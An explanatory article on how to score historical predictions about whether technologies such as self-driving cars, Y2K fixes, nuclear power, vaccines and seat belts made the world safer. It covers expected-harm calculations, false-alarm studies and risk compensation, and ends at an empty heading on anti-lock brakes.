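# The track record of predictions about whether a technology would make the world safer

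## How to tell whether a prediction about safety was right

Inventors, scientists, officials and campaigners have long predicted whether a new technology would make the world safer or more dangerous. They have done so for weapons, nuclear power, genetic engineering, encryption, social media and artificial intelligence, often while deciding whether to build, fund, ban or publish them. These predictions are hard to score because many forecasters never said exactly what they expected, and nobody can observe the risk the world would have faced without the technology.

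### Three kinds of prediction

A forecaster may predict that a technology will work, that it will have a particular effect, or that its combined effects will raise or lower risk. For self-driving cars, a prediction of the first kind is that a computer can steer through city traffic. One of the second kind is that it will prevent crashes by drunk drivers, which is fairly easy to judge because computers don't get drunk. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, reported that alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes in the United States and distraction in 10 percent. But they also warned that automated cars might handle some conditions worse than people do, and that a cyberattack could cause new kinds of crashes. A prediction of the third kind, that the roads will become safer, has to account for all these effects together.

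A forecaster can therefore be right about a technology's feasibility and main effect and still be wrong about safety. Someone who thinks a machine is impossible may also be right about what it would do if it existed.

### Net effect on risk

The net effect on risk is the change in expected harm that a technology causes, all effects added, compared with a world without it. Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its size. Each causal route by which the technology raises or lowers risk is a channel. Suppose that channel *i* leads to a harm of size *hᵢ*, and that this harm has probability *pᵢ* with the technology and *qᵢ* without it. Then:

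net effect = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) × *hᵢ*

where the sum runs over all the channels. (If the technology also changes the size of the harm, as a seat belt does, one multiplies probability by size in each world and then subtracts.) A negative total means safer and a positive total means more dangerous. This direction, whatever the size, is the sign of the net effect.

The *qᵢ* describe what would have happened without the technology, or without the decision in question. These two counterfactuals can differ a good deal. If a laboratory builds something that a rival would have built six months later, the effects of its decision are six months of the technology's effects, plus any effects of the laboratory having been first. A prediction about the decision can therefore be right while a prediction about the technology is wrong.

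A safety device might cut the yearly chance of an accident from 10 percent to 6 percent. If an accident causes 100 units of harm, this lowers expected harm by 4 units. But if the device also introduces a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that causes 5,000 units of harm, that adds 5 units, so expected harm rises by 1 unit and the device makes things more dangerous. If the chance of disaster is 0.05 percent, it adds only 2.5 units, and expected harm falls by 1.5. The device reduces expected harm only if the chance of disaster is below 0.08 percent.

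If a thousand sites use the device for a year, accidents should drop from about 100 to about 60, and everyone will notice. But if the sites are independent, the dangerous version of the device has a 37 percent chance of getting through that year without a disaster, and the safe version has a 61 percent chance. A year without a disaster is therefore only weak evidence about which version people have bought, even though the version determines whether the device makes the world safer or more dangerous.

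Kalra and Paddock calculated how many trials without a failure are needed to demonstrate reliability. If *R* is the probability of getting through one trial without failure, establishing that reliability with confidence *C* takes ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*) failure-free trials. For the device above, showing with 95 percent confidence that the disaster rate is below 0.08 percent takes about 3,700 site-years without a disaster. For cars, showing that they match the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Once deaths occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent takes about 8.8 billion miles.

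The robotaxi company Waymo reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, with 92 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That means about 3 such crashes instead of an expected 38, which is strong evidence about serious crashes. It is much weaker evidence about deaths alone, because Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and it is almost no evidence about the risk of a cyberattack on the whole fleet at once. According to Quartz (2026), the total had passed 220 million miles by March 2026, and the reduction was 94 percent. Data from a single city provide much less evidence. Waymo (2026) calculated that a typical driver covering the fleet's 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 serious crashes. A fleet no safer than that driver would have a 30 percent chance of having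 none.

### Verdicts and ways of reasoning

Five verdicts cover the possible outcomes of a prediction about safety.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The evidence supports the sign that the forecaster predicted |
| Wrong | The evidence supports the opposite sign, or shows that a feared harm was never there |
| Mixed | Part of the prediction held and part failed, or the channels pull in opposite directions and no one can yet add them up |
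| Averted | People acted on a warning, and so may have prevented the harm |
| Open | Too little time has passed, or too little evidence exists |

A false alarm is a warning that a technology will cause a harm that later evidence shows it does not cause, and it counts as a wrong prediction. If people took precautions in the meantime, the absence of harm is not enough to show that the warning was a false alarm.

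Whether a prediction came true is separate from how the forecaster reached it. The scare over the "Y2K bug" includes examples of four ways of reasoning. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, and in the late 1990s many people feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail all at once. The economist John Quiggin, one of the Australian sceptics at the time, later reviewed the arguments in *The Y2K scare* (2005).

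Single-mechanism reasoning means predicting whether a technology will make the world safer or more dangerous from one causal pathway and treating the rest as minor. For example, the standard Y2K story was that failures would be everywhere because two-digit dates were everywhere. Quiggin observed that people had extended a plausible claim about old mainframes in this way to lifts, fax machines and vending machines.

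In multi-channel reasoning, a forecaster lists and weighs several ways a technology could affect safety, including how users and opponents will react. A forecaster who applied this to Y2K would have noticed that engineers design critical systems to fail safely (level crossing gates close when the power fails) and that office workers are used to working around broken computers. They would also have noticed that accounting errors would surface over many months, since some organisations began their fiscal year 2000 in 1999.

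Reference-class reasoning starts from how often similar past cases had a given outcome. For example, Quiggin argued that leap years must have been causing errors in badly written date code since the 1960s, and that nobody had thought the results worth reporting.

A quantitative model calculates a prediction from stated probabilities and sizes of harm. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 35 percent of Y2K failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so the estimate implied that none would fail in 2000 either.

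A scorer should code the reasoning from the forecaster's own text, not from the outcome. Once a prediction has failed, the channel that made it fail is obvious, and a scorer can too easily conclude that the forecaster focused on one mechanism and ignored the rest. If scorers do this often enough, multi-channel reasoning will seem more accurate by definition. In fact it can fail too. A forecaster who listed both channels of the device above, but guessed 0.05 percent when the true figure was 0.1 percent, reasoned well and still got the sign wrong. By the same rule, anyone coding Quiggin's own forecast should use the sceptical pieces he published in 1999, because by 2005 everyone knew the outcome.

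### Why the scoring goes wrong

The hardest part is knowing what would have happened if people had acted differently. Y2K is about as good a test of this as history offers, because some countries prepared and others barely did. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force told travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany around New Year, but Italy had no serious problems when the date changed.

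Scientific American reported that American officials denied exaggerating the problem and said they had averted it, at a cost of more than 100 billion dollars in the United States alone. Defenders of the programme suggested that countries that had done little depended less on computers or had borrowed American fixes. Quiggin answered that Italy was full of computers, that by the standard story the countries with the oldest systems should have suffered most, and that if borrowing worked so well, Australia should have tried it. These arguments seem to show that the predicted cascade of failures was a false alarm, but they don't refute the narrower warning that some large systems needed repair. "Averted" is a fair verdict on that warning, since Quiggin accepted that the work had prevented some minor problems, and wrote in a later blog post, *Y2K*, that programmers in big organisations remembered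 a huge effort that fixed plenty of real bugs.

When people heed a warning and the harm doesn't happen, the warning may have prevented the harm or may have been needless. Judging it requires evidence that the harm would otherwise have occurred. Such evidence exists for the ozone layer, but nothing comparable exists for the Y2K computer bug. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone, and governments later agreed to stop most production. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which production instead grew by 3 percent a year. In that simulation, 17 percent of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. Nobody can check the assumed growth rate, so the exact percentages deserve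 some caution. But laboratory work and atmospheric measurements had independently confirmed the chemistry, and scientists had observed the ozone hole over Antarctica.

The verdict on a prediction can also depend on when it is judged. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew for 24 years without a fatal accident. On 25 July 2000 debris from a burst tyre started a fire, and the crash outside Paris killed 113 people. The Christian Science Monitor's *'World's favorite airline' flys a little slower* noted that this one accident took Concorde from statistically the safest plane in the sky to one of the least safe. Only twelve were in service, with few flying hours between them, so the earlier reputation was based on very little evidence. A forecaster who called the plane safe would have been judged right in June and wrong in August, though the design and tyres had not changed. A verdict on a technology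 that fails rarely but severely therefore needs a date, and should often be "open".

A stake in a forecast, or in how it is later judged, doesn't make the forecast or the figures behind it false, but it is a reason to look for a second source. Quiggin doubted that consultants selling repairs had caused the Y2K scare, though they profited from it. He thought fear of blame mattered more. A manager who argued for waiting and fixing whatever broke stood to gain little if that saved money, and risked a career if something important failed. A manager who demanded a full overhaul was safe either way, since a quiet New Year would look like proof that the overhaul had worked. The Australian government's project office later published a 17-page report on the programme that did not attempt to compare costs and benefits. Interests can also bias people towards reassurance. Quartz reported critics' calls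 for more independent evaluation of Waymo, since much of the data comes from the company or from studies done with its partners.

### The famous errors

People mostly remember the forecasts that failed spectacularly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used several of them in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that experts cannot see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he was running one three years later. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine." The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the same three cases in *The Precipice* (2020), adding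 that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the morning after Rutherford's remark.

Michael Aird agreed with most of what Ord and Yudkowsky wanted to show, but he thought the cases were less clear than they looked. *Failures in technology forecasting* (Aird, 2020) draws much of its argument from Ord's own footnotes. The only source for Wright's prediction is a speech Wright gave in 1908, when the story made him look good, and he may have made the original remark in a moment of frustration. Fermi spoke of a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, said he meant ten percent. Things with a ten percent chance do happen, so he may have made a sound estimate and described it poorly. His colleague Isidor Rabi, reasoning from expected harm, retorted that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard looked for a chain reaction partly because Rutherford's dismissal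 had annoyed him, so Rutherford's prediction contributed to its own failure.

The *Times* report of Rutherford's remarks, reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), has him discussing the bombardment of atoms with protons, which really was a hopeless way to produce power. The same physics blog describes the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose because he foresaw a terrible weapon. Jenkin's reading of his motives is hard to prove, but Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes Rutherford as afraid that people might release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. If so, Rutherford, who is famous for being wrong about feasibility, also had a private view about the danger that almost nobody quotes.

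People tend to drop the qualifications when they retell such stories. In its introduction, *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview with Ord, lists the Fermi and Wright stories among the surprising facts in his book but leaves out the ten percent and the 1908 speech.

Aird's more serious objection was to the sample. People who look for expert blunders will find a handful whether experts are right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent, so a handful of blunders is little evidence of how often experts are right. Yudkowsky's essay itself mentions the missing cases, in which people correctly said that flight was decades away.

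One reader of Aird's post objected that a forecast that provokes its own refutation is still a failed forecast, and a rather alarming one. Another said that an expert who says "remote" and means ten percent misleads the public as badly as one who is mistaken. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even hand-picked cases are informative when the pool is small. If there have been about a hundred important technologies and two of them surprised nearly the whole world, he reasoned, the rate of such surprises is at least 2 percent. Aird called this a good point. These replies support the limited claim that an expert's denial is no guarantee, which Aird had accepted from the start, but they don't show how often such denials are wrong.

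The famous cases are even less useful for judging predictions about safety, because Wright, Fermi and Rutherford were all predicting whether something could be done. A collection of notorious safety predictions would have the same selection bias, since people are unlikely to quote a forecaster who correctly said that a valve would make boilers a little safer. To avoid this bias, researchers can choose forecasts by a fixed rule before looking at the outcomes, as some compilers of scored collections have tried to do, or collect forecasts before the outcomes are known, as organisers of forecasting tournaments do.

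## Studies that scored many predictions at once

Several researchers have scored each forecast in a long list by a stated rule and counted how many came true. Most checked whether the predicted technologies arrived. A few looked at predicted effects or at warnings of harm, which are more relevant to safety.

### Whether technologies arrived

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight experts check the list. Each expert rated every forecast from 1 to 5, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. A rating of 1 or 2 meant the forecast had come true, 3 meant it still might, and 4 or 5 meant it was wrong. About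 45 percent of the forecasts counted as accurate, with an average rating of 2 or lower.

Albright also divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those on computers and communications were correct, but in every other field no more than half were. Albright thought this was because computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 while its cost fell, so a forecaster could extend the trend. The forecasts the panel rated highest included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The four it rated lowest included human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining, and a cheap and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. Missile defence matters a great deal for safety, but the panel judged only whether such a defence existed, not whether it made the world safer.

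Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. This might have been loose wording, but Muehlhauser found more evidence in the same chapter, which lists another 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. They must therefore have put the first hundred above 83 percent. It is harder to say whether 45 percent is a bad score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, and many of the entries were too vague to judge with confidence.

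Military forecasters seem to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about the equipment of 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. A statement counted as fully true if someone in any technologically developed country had tested and qualified a working system, was selling one, or had put one into service, even as an experiment. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed, and the average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, the same pattern Albright found.

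Part of that gap comes from forecasters contradicting each other. The lowest average, 0.50, was for nine statements about weapons that hit targets in direct view. One source predicted that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have lasers or electromagnetic guns, while others predicted that aircraft would have both, so at most seven of the nine statements could be entirely true.

Kott and Perconti scored forecasts generously by giving full marks if even one experimental system existed anywhere in the world, but harshly by removing the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became a flat prediction. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which have the largest effects on safety. They also didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to mention, an omission they called a more profound limitation than the others. Both worked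 at the US Army Research Laboratory, which had some stake in their conclusion that such forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending.

Changing the scoring rule can greatly change the success rate. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which 14 percent of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 percent of shorter ones. But Fye's team required the event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30 percent of the forecast's length. A technology predicted for 20 years ahead had to appear between years 14 and 26, so one that arrived after 10 years counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti would have given it full marks. A later review by the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that forecasts over every time frame beat an uninformed guess, and that no time frame was more accurate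 than another. The 14 and 76 percent figures are therefore weak evidence that one group of forecasters was better than the other.

### What technologies would do

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions of technical change with predictions of its effects. Its sample was 1,556 predictions published in the United States, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980). Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the changes themselves. People who expected no change were about as accurate as people who expected change.

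This difference makes sense because a prediction about effects can fail in more ways. The technology has to arrive, people have to adopt it, and they have to use it roughly as the forecaster imagined. If each step has an 80 percent chance, all three together have a chance of about 51 percent. The scores should be compared with care, though, because random guesses about whether a technology will make the world safer or more dangerous are right about half the time, while random guesses about a specific invention and a specific effect are almost always wrong. A score of 45 percent may show real skill at predicting inventions, but it would be no better than chance for predictions about whether a technology will make the world safer or more dangerous.

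Expertise improved accuracy little, if at all. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. But Armstrong, a forecasting researcher who thought that clients should hire the cheapest expert, wrote of the same study that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do a little better than outsiders. Later research, including Philip Tetlock's, has examined which forecasters do better and why.

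In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published a study of forecasts about the telephone. According to Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet*, he found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together. Most of the forecasts he collected had little market analysis. An engineer can work out what a telephone can do, but what people use it for also depends on what they will pay and what else they can buy. In 1893 a Hungarian entrepreneur started a newspaper that subscribers listened to by telephone. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* says it carried news, stock prices and evening concerts, and gained more than six thousand subscribers. The service worked well, but radio later did the same job and broadcasting by telephone died out.

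Some early commentators also predicted that the telephone would defeat crime. This idea came from journalists and reformers, not from the people developing the telephone system or experts in law enforcement. It looks naive in hindsight, but scoring it properly would require knowing how much crime there would have been without telephones, which victims use to call the police and criminals use to plan. Pool was well aware of this problem, and American Heritage quotes him as saying that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction."

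Book and Frontani applied Pool's approach to the internet. With their students at Elon University, they collected 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995, mostly from the press, with *The New York Times* and *Wired* magazine as the main sources, and sorted them into nine themes. Some people expected the internet to make the world more democratic, for instance, and others expected it to leave users without privacy. They describe no scale for marking predictions right or wrong, so the catalogue is a good place to find early claims about the internet but has no accuracy rate to compare with Wise's.

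### Warnings of harm

A warning that a technology is dangerous is closer to a prediction about safety than a forecast that the technology will exist. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, including warnings about fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) also lists asbestos, X-rays and the drug thalidomide. Mazur took the cases from Edward Lawless's 1977 book of public controversies over technology. Because the cases were old, scientists had had another thirty years to find out who was right.

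Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid, or 58 percent. If the cases were a random sample of such warnings, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 41 to 74 percent, so the sample is too small to show whether most such warnings were true. The sample is also not random, because Lawless chose controversies that had reached the public, which excluded warnings that no newspaper printed. But Lawless chose many of the cases before anyone knew how they would end, which is an advantage over a collection of famous blunders.

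Mazur then looked for signs of a valid warning that people could have noticed at the time. The most useful was the source. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those that reached the press from government officials or citizen advocates. Valid warnings also tended to appear when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. Heavily promoted warnings were neither more nor less likely to be valid, according to Mazur's finding as quoted in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources, the magazine of the institute that published the book.

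According to the same review, Rachel Carson's attack on DDT in *Silent Spring* lacked both of the helpful features. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and the book came out soon after a real scare over thalidomide and one over weedkiller on cranberries that Mazur considered false. Anyone relying on the two features would have discounted one of the most influential environmental warnings of the century. Mazur also found the features by searching the same 31 cases they are supposed to explain. With so few cases, some features will separate true from false warnings by luck, and the only way to tell which ones help is to test them on a new set of warnings.

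A second group of researchers studied warnings that critics had already dismissed. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a harmless activity, and found 88. Hansen and Tickner described the work again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a 2013 volume for the European Environment Agency. They counted only four of the cases as real false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose it.

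| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were saccharin, irradiated food, an expected swine flu epidemic and an expected return of a maize disease. Experiments had shown that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism seems to be specific to rats. American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Reviews from the 1980s onwards found irradiated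 food safe to eat. The other two warnings were about natural diseases, so only two of the four concerned the dangers of a technology.

### Why 18 out of 31 and 4 out of 88 can both be right

These results need not conflict, because the studies started from different groups of cases. Mazur began with warnings and found that 42 percent were false. Hansen and Tickner began with complaints about overreaction and found that fewer than 5 percent of the alleged false alarms really were false.

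An invented example shows how both can hold. Suppose there are 100 warnings, of which 58 are valid and 42 are false. Regulators act on 50 of the valid warnings but on only 4 of the false ones. Critics then accuse them of overreacting in 32 cases, made up of 28 valid warnings and all 4 false ones. Anyone who checks the critics' list will find that one case in eight was a false alarm, although 42 percent of the original warnings were false. The other 38 false warnings are missing from the list because nobody regulated anything. (One in eight is also the share in the real data if one counts only the 28 real risks and the 4 false alarms.)

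The row for alarms without regulation contains several such cases. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Large studies found no link, and ten of the original paper's twelve authors withdrew their support for its findings. Hansen and Tickner exclude the claim because no government restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but the warning still did harm, since vaccination rates in Britain fell for a time. Their figure of four is therefore far too low as a general count of false alarms.

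Few of the 88 cases were really false alarms, partly because the critics' lists were poor. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and articles, several by opponents of environmental regulation, and the lists included global warming, the ozone hole and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

Hansen and Tickner also had a point of view. Their chapter belongs to a series called *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume covered only hazards that governments had ignored for too long. They concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. The second claim goes beyond their data, because they didn't collect and count missed dangers by a comparable rule. Their standards of proof also favoured precaution. To call an alarm false, they required high confidence that there was no harm, and when scientific panels disagreed,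 they usually didn't count the alarm as false. The statistician Louis Anthony Cox objected that they were much less strict about calling a risk real. His examples, in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), include treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes, which could lead them to classify a nonexistent risk as real.

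The 32 unsettled cases leave a lot of room for this disagreement. If all of them turned out to be harmless activities that regulators had restricted, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 percent of the total. That assumption is extreme, but with so many cases unsettled, the study can't support a precise figure. Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and published the full list so that others could try.

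Mazur's count has the opposite weakness, because it puts all 31 warnings into one of two groups, with no third group for cases that science hasn't settled. Mazur also worried openly about the harm done by acting on false warnings, such as wasted money and lost public trust in regulators, and Hansen and Tickner name him among the critics who say that precaution stifles innovation. Mazur's book is a cited source for seven of the 88 alleged false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner rated none of the seven a genuine false alarm. They considered the cranberry scare unsettled, and classed mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer MSG as real risks. If Mazur counted those last two as false and was wrong about both, the number of valid warnings would rise from 18 to 20, or 65 percent, which is still well inside the original interval. So Mazur's rough conclusion, that true and false warnings were both common,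 holds up better than either side's view of who was overreacting.

### What nobody added up

None of these studies scores a technology's net effect on risk. Albright's panel and the army scientists judged whether predicted technologies existed. Wise scored effects, but not their combined result for safety. Mazur, like Hansen and Tickner, asked whether a particular hazard was real, which is only one part of a technology's effect on risk. A warning that X-rays can harm patients can be valid even if X-rays make medicine safer overall. Even the finding on irradiated food covers only the people who eat it, because Hansen and Tickner did not find similar evidence of safety for workers or against the risk that terrorists might exploit large-scale irradiation.

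Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, come closest to addressing the question. They examined cases in which a measure against one risk was said to have created another. Some of the alleged trade-offs had never occurred. They concluded that in many others, regulators could have foreseen the second risk and avoided it by looking for a safer alternative.

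Nitrites in cured meat are an example of such a trade-off. They can form compounds that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning. American regulators considered a ban in the late 1970s and decided against it because no single substitute did everything that nitrites did. In 1978 they instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that residual nitrite in cured meat later fell to a fifth of its earlier level with no loss of protection against botulism. Someone who had correctly predicted only the cancer risk from nitrites, or only the botulism risk from a ban, would have had little idea of the best policy.

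The 1976 swine flu vaccination program is the closest to a case where we can count both the benefits and the harms. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza, related to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Officials relied heavily on precedent, since no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population, and many of the scientists he consulted thought there was little to lose. About 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but around one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million among everyone else. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths.

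The programme made Americans less safe in the end, but it may well have been sensible judged by expected harm. At the higher of those rates, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of the syndrome and, if the same proportion died, roughly 110 deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 people in the United States. If the vaccine prevented every death in a pandemic of that size, the risk was justified as long as the chance of the pandemic was at least about 1 in 600. If it prevented only half of the deaths, the chance had to be at least about 1 in 300.

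That calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, thought that distribution would take too long and that people would die while they waited. Compared with storing the vaccine, immediate vaccination would have saved only the people who fell ill during the delay, so a pandemic would have had to be more likely to justify it.

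## Safety devices and safer substitutes

Road deaths are far easier to count than the deaths an epidemic would have caused if it had happened. Police record nearly all road deaths, and states and countries introduced the same safety devices at different times, so researchers can compare places with and without the devices. But economists and psychologists still argued for decades about whether seat belts and better brakes saved lives, because people in safer cars might drive less carefully.

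### Risk compensation

In 1938 the psychologist James Gibson and the engineer Laurence Crooks wrote that better brakes would not by themselves make driving any safer. They argued that a driver soon learns that the car stops in a shorter distance and then leaves less room in front of it. Researchers call this risk compensation. When a device makes a given way of driving less dangerous and drivers believe it does, they drive faster to save time, which cancels some of the added safety.

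A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

share lost = 1 − (actual gain ÷ engineering gain)

The engineering gain is how much harm would fall if nobody changed their behaviour. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, uses an equivalent formula and gives examples from across its range. In one experiment, drivers waited at a junction and chose the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Faster acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so they gave up 74 percent of the gain.

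If the share of a device's benefit lost to riskier behavior is 1, the device has no effect on safety, and if it is above 1, the device makes things more dangerous. In a 1972 study, cars hit about twice as many people, relative to the number crossing, at painted pedestrian crossings as at unpainted ones, so the paint may have made crossing more dangerous. The share can also be negative if a device reminds people of the danger and makes them more careful.

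The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde expected people to offset the entire benefit of a safety device in the long run. Wilde (2011), in *Accident Models: Risk Homeostasis*, compared people to a thermostat. They accept a certain level of risk, and if a new device takes them below it, they behave less cautiously until they return to it. The British researcher Reuben Smeed had already rejected this idea in 1949. He agreed that drivers would offset some of the benefit of better roads, but saw no reason why they should always offset it exactly. He expected some measures to reduce accidents and others to increase them.

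### Seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other features, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman then estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He projected forward the earlier statistical relationship between road deaths and economic and other conditions, and compared the result with the actual death rate. Peltzman later recalled in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his research assistant couldn't find any benefit. In 1975 he concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He thought people inside cars were more likely to survive a crash, but that drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians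 and cyclists.

With this method, any other change on American roads in those years could look like an effect of the rules. The method was also a poor test of seat belts, because only about 15 percent of Americans wore them before states began to require it in the 1980s. A belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by about 45 percent, so belts could have prevented only about 7 percent of deaths inside cars, an effect that is easy to miss in a national trend.

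Other economists got different answers from similar data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but much too little to cancel the engineering gain. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the effect was large, though they couldn't estimate it precisely.

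A better test came from laws requiring seat belt use, which American states adopted one by one from December 1984. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use and deaths in every state from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a car's seat belts can't protect. If belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die as more drivers buckle up.

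A simple comparison seems to show that seat belts cause deaths, but people are more likely to wear belts when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts cause no deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had produced. Deaths inside cars fell, and the effect on people outside them was not statistically significant.

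They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year in their data, so careless driving would have had to raise that number by 30 to 60 percent to cancel the benefit. The federal government's estimate of 5,536 lives saved was right about the direction but probably too high by a factor of two to four. The gap could arise without risk compensation, because cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law. If they also crash less often, putting belts on them saves fewer lives than putting belts on average drivers.

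*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. Most of the paper's estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars, but several that weighted states by population showed an increase after states strengthened their laws. Some drivers may therefore compensate a little by driving less carefully, but the claim that this cancels the whole benefit looks wrong.

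In a similar debate in Britain, the geographer John Adams, a supporter of Wilde's theory, told Parliament that a compulsory seat belt law would soon cause as many deaths among other road users as it prevented in cars. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, reports that Parliament insisted on studies of the law, and that two years later they showed no sign of this. That account may be too simple, since Cohen and Einav list a 1986 study by Harvey and Durbin that found more deaths among people outside cars. Adams may have been right that the law would put them in more danger, but wrong that this would cancel the benefit.

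### Anti-lock brakes

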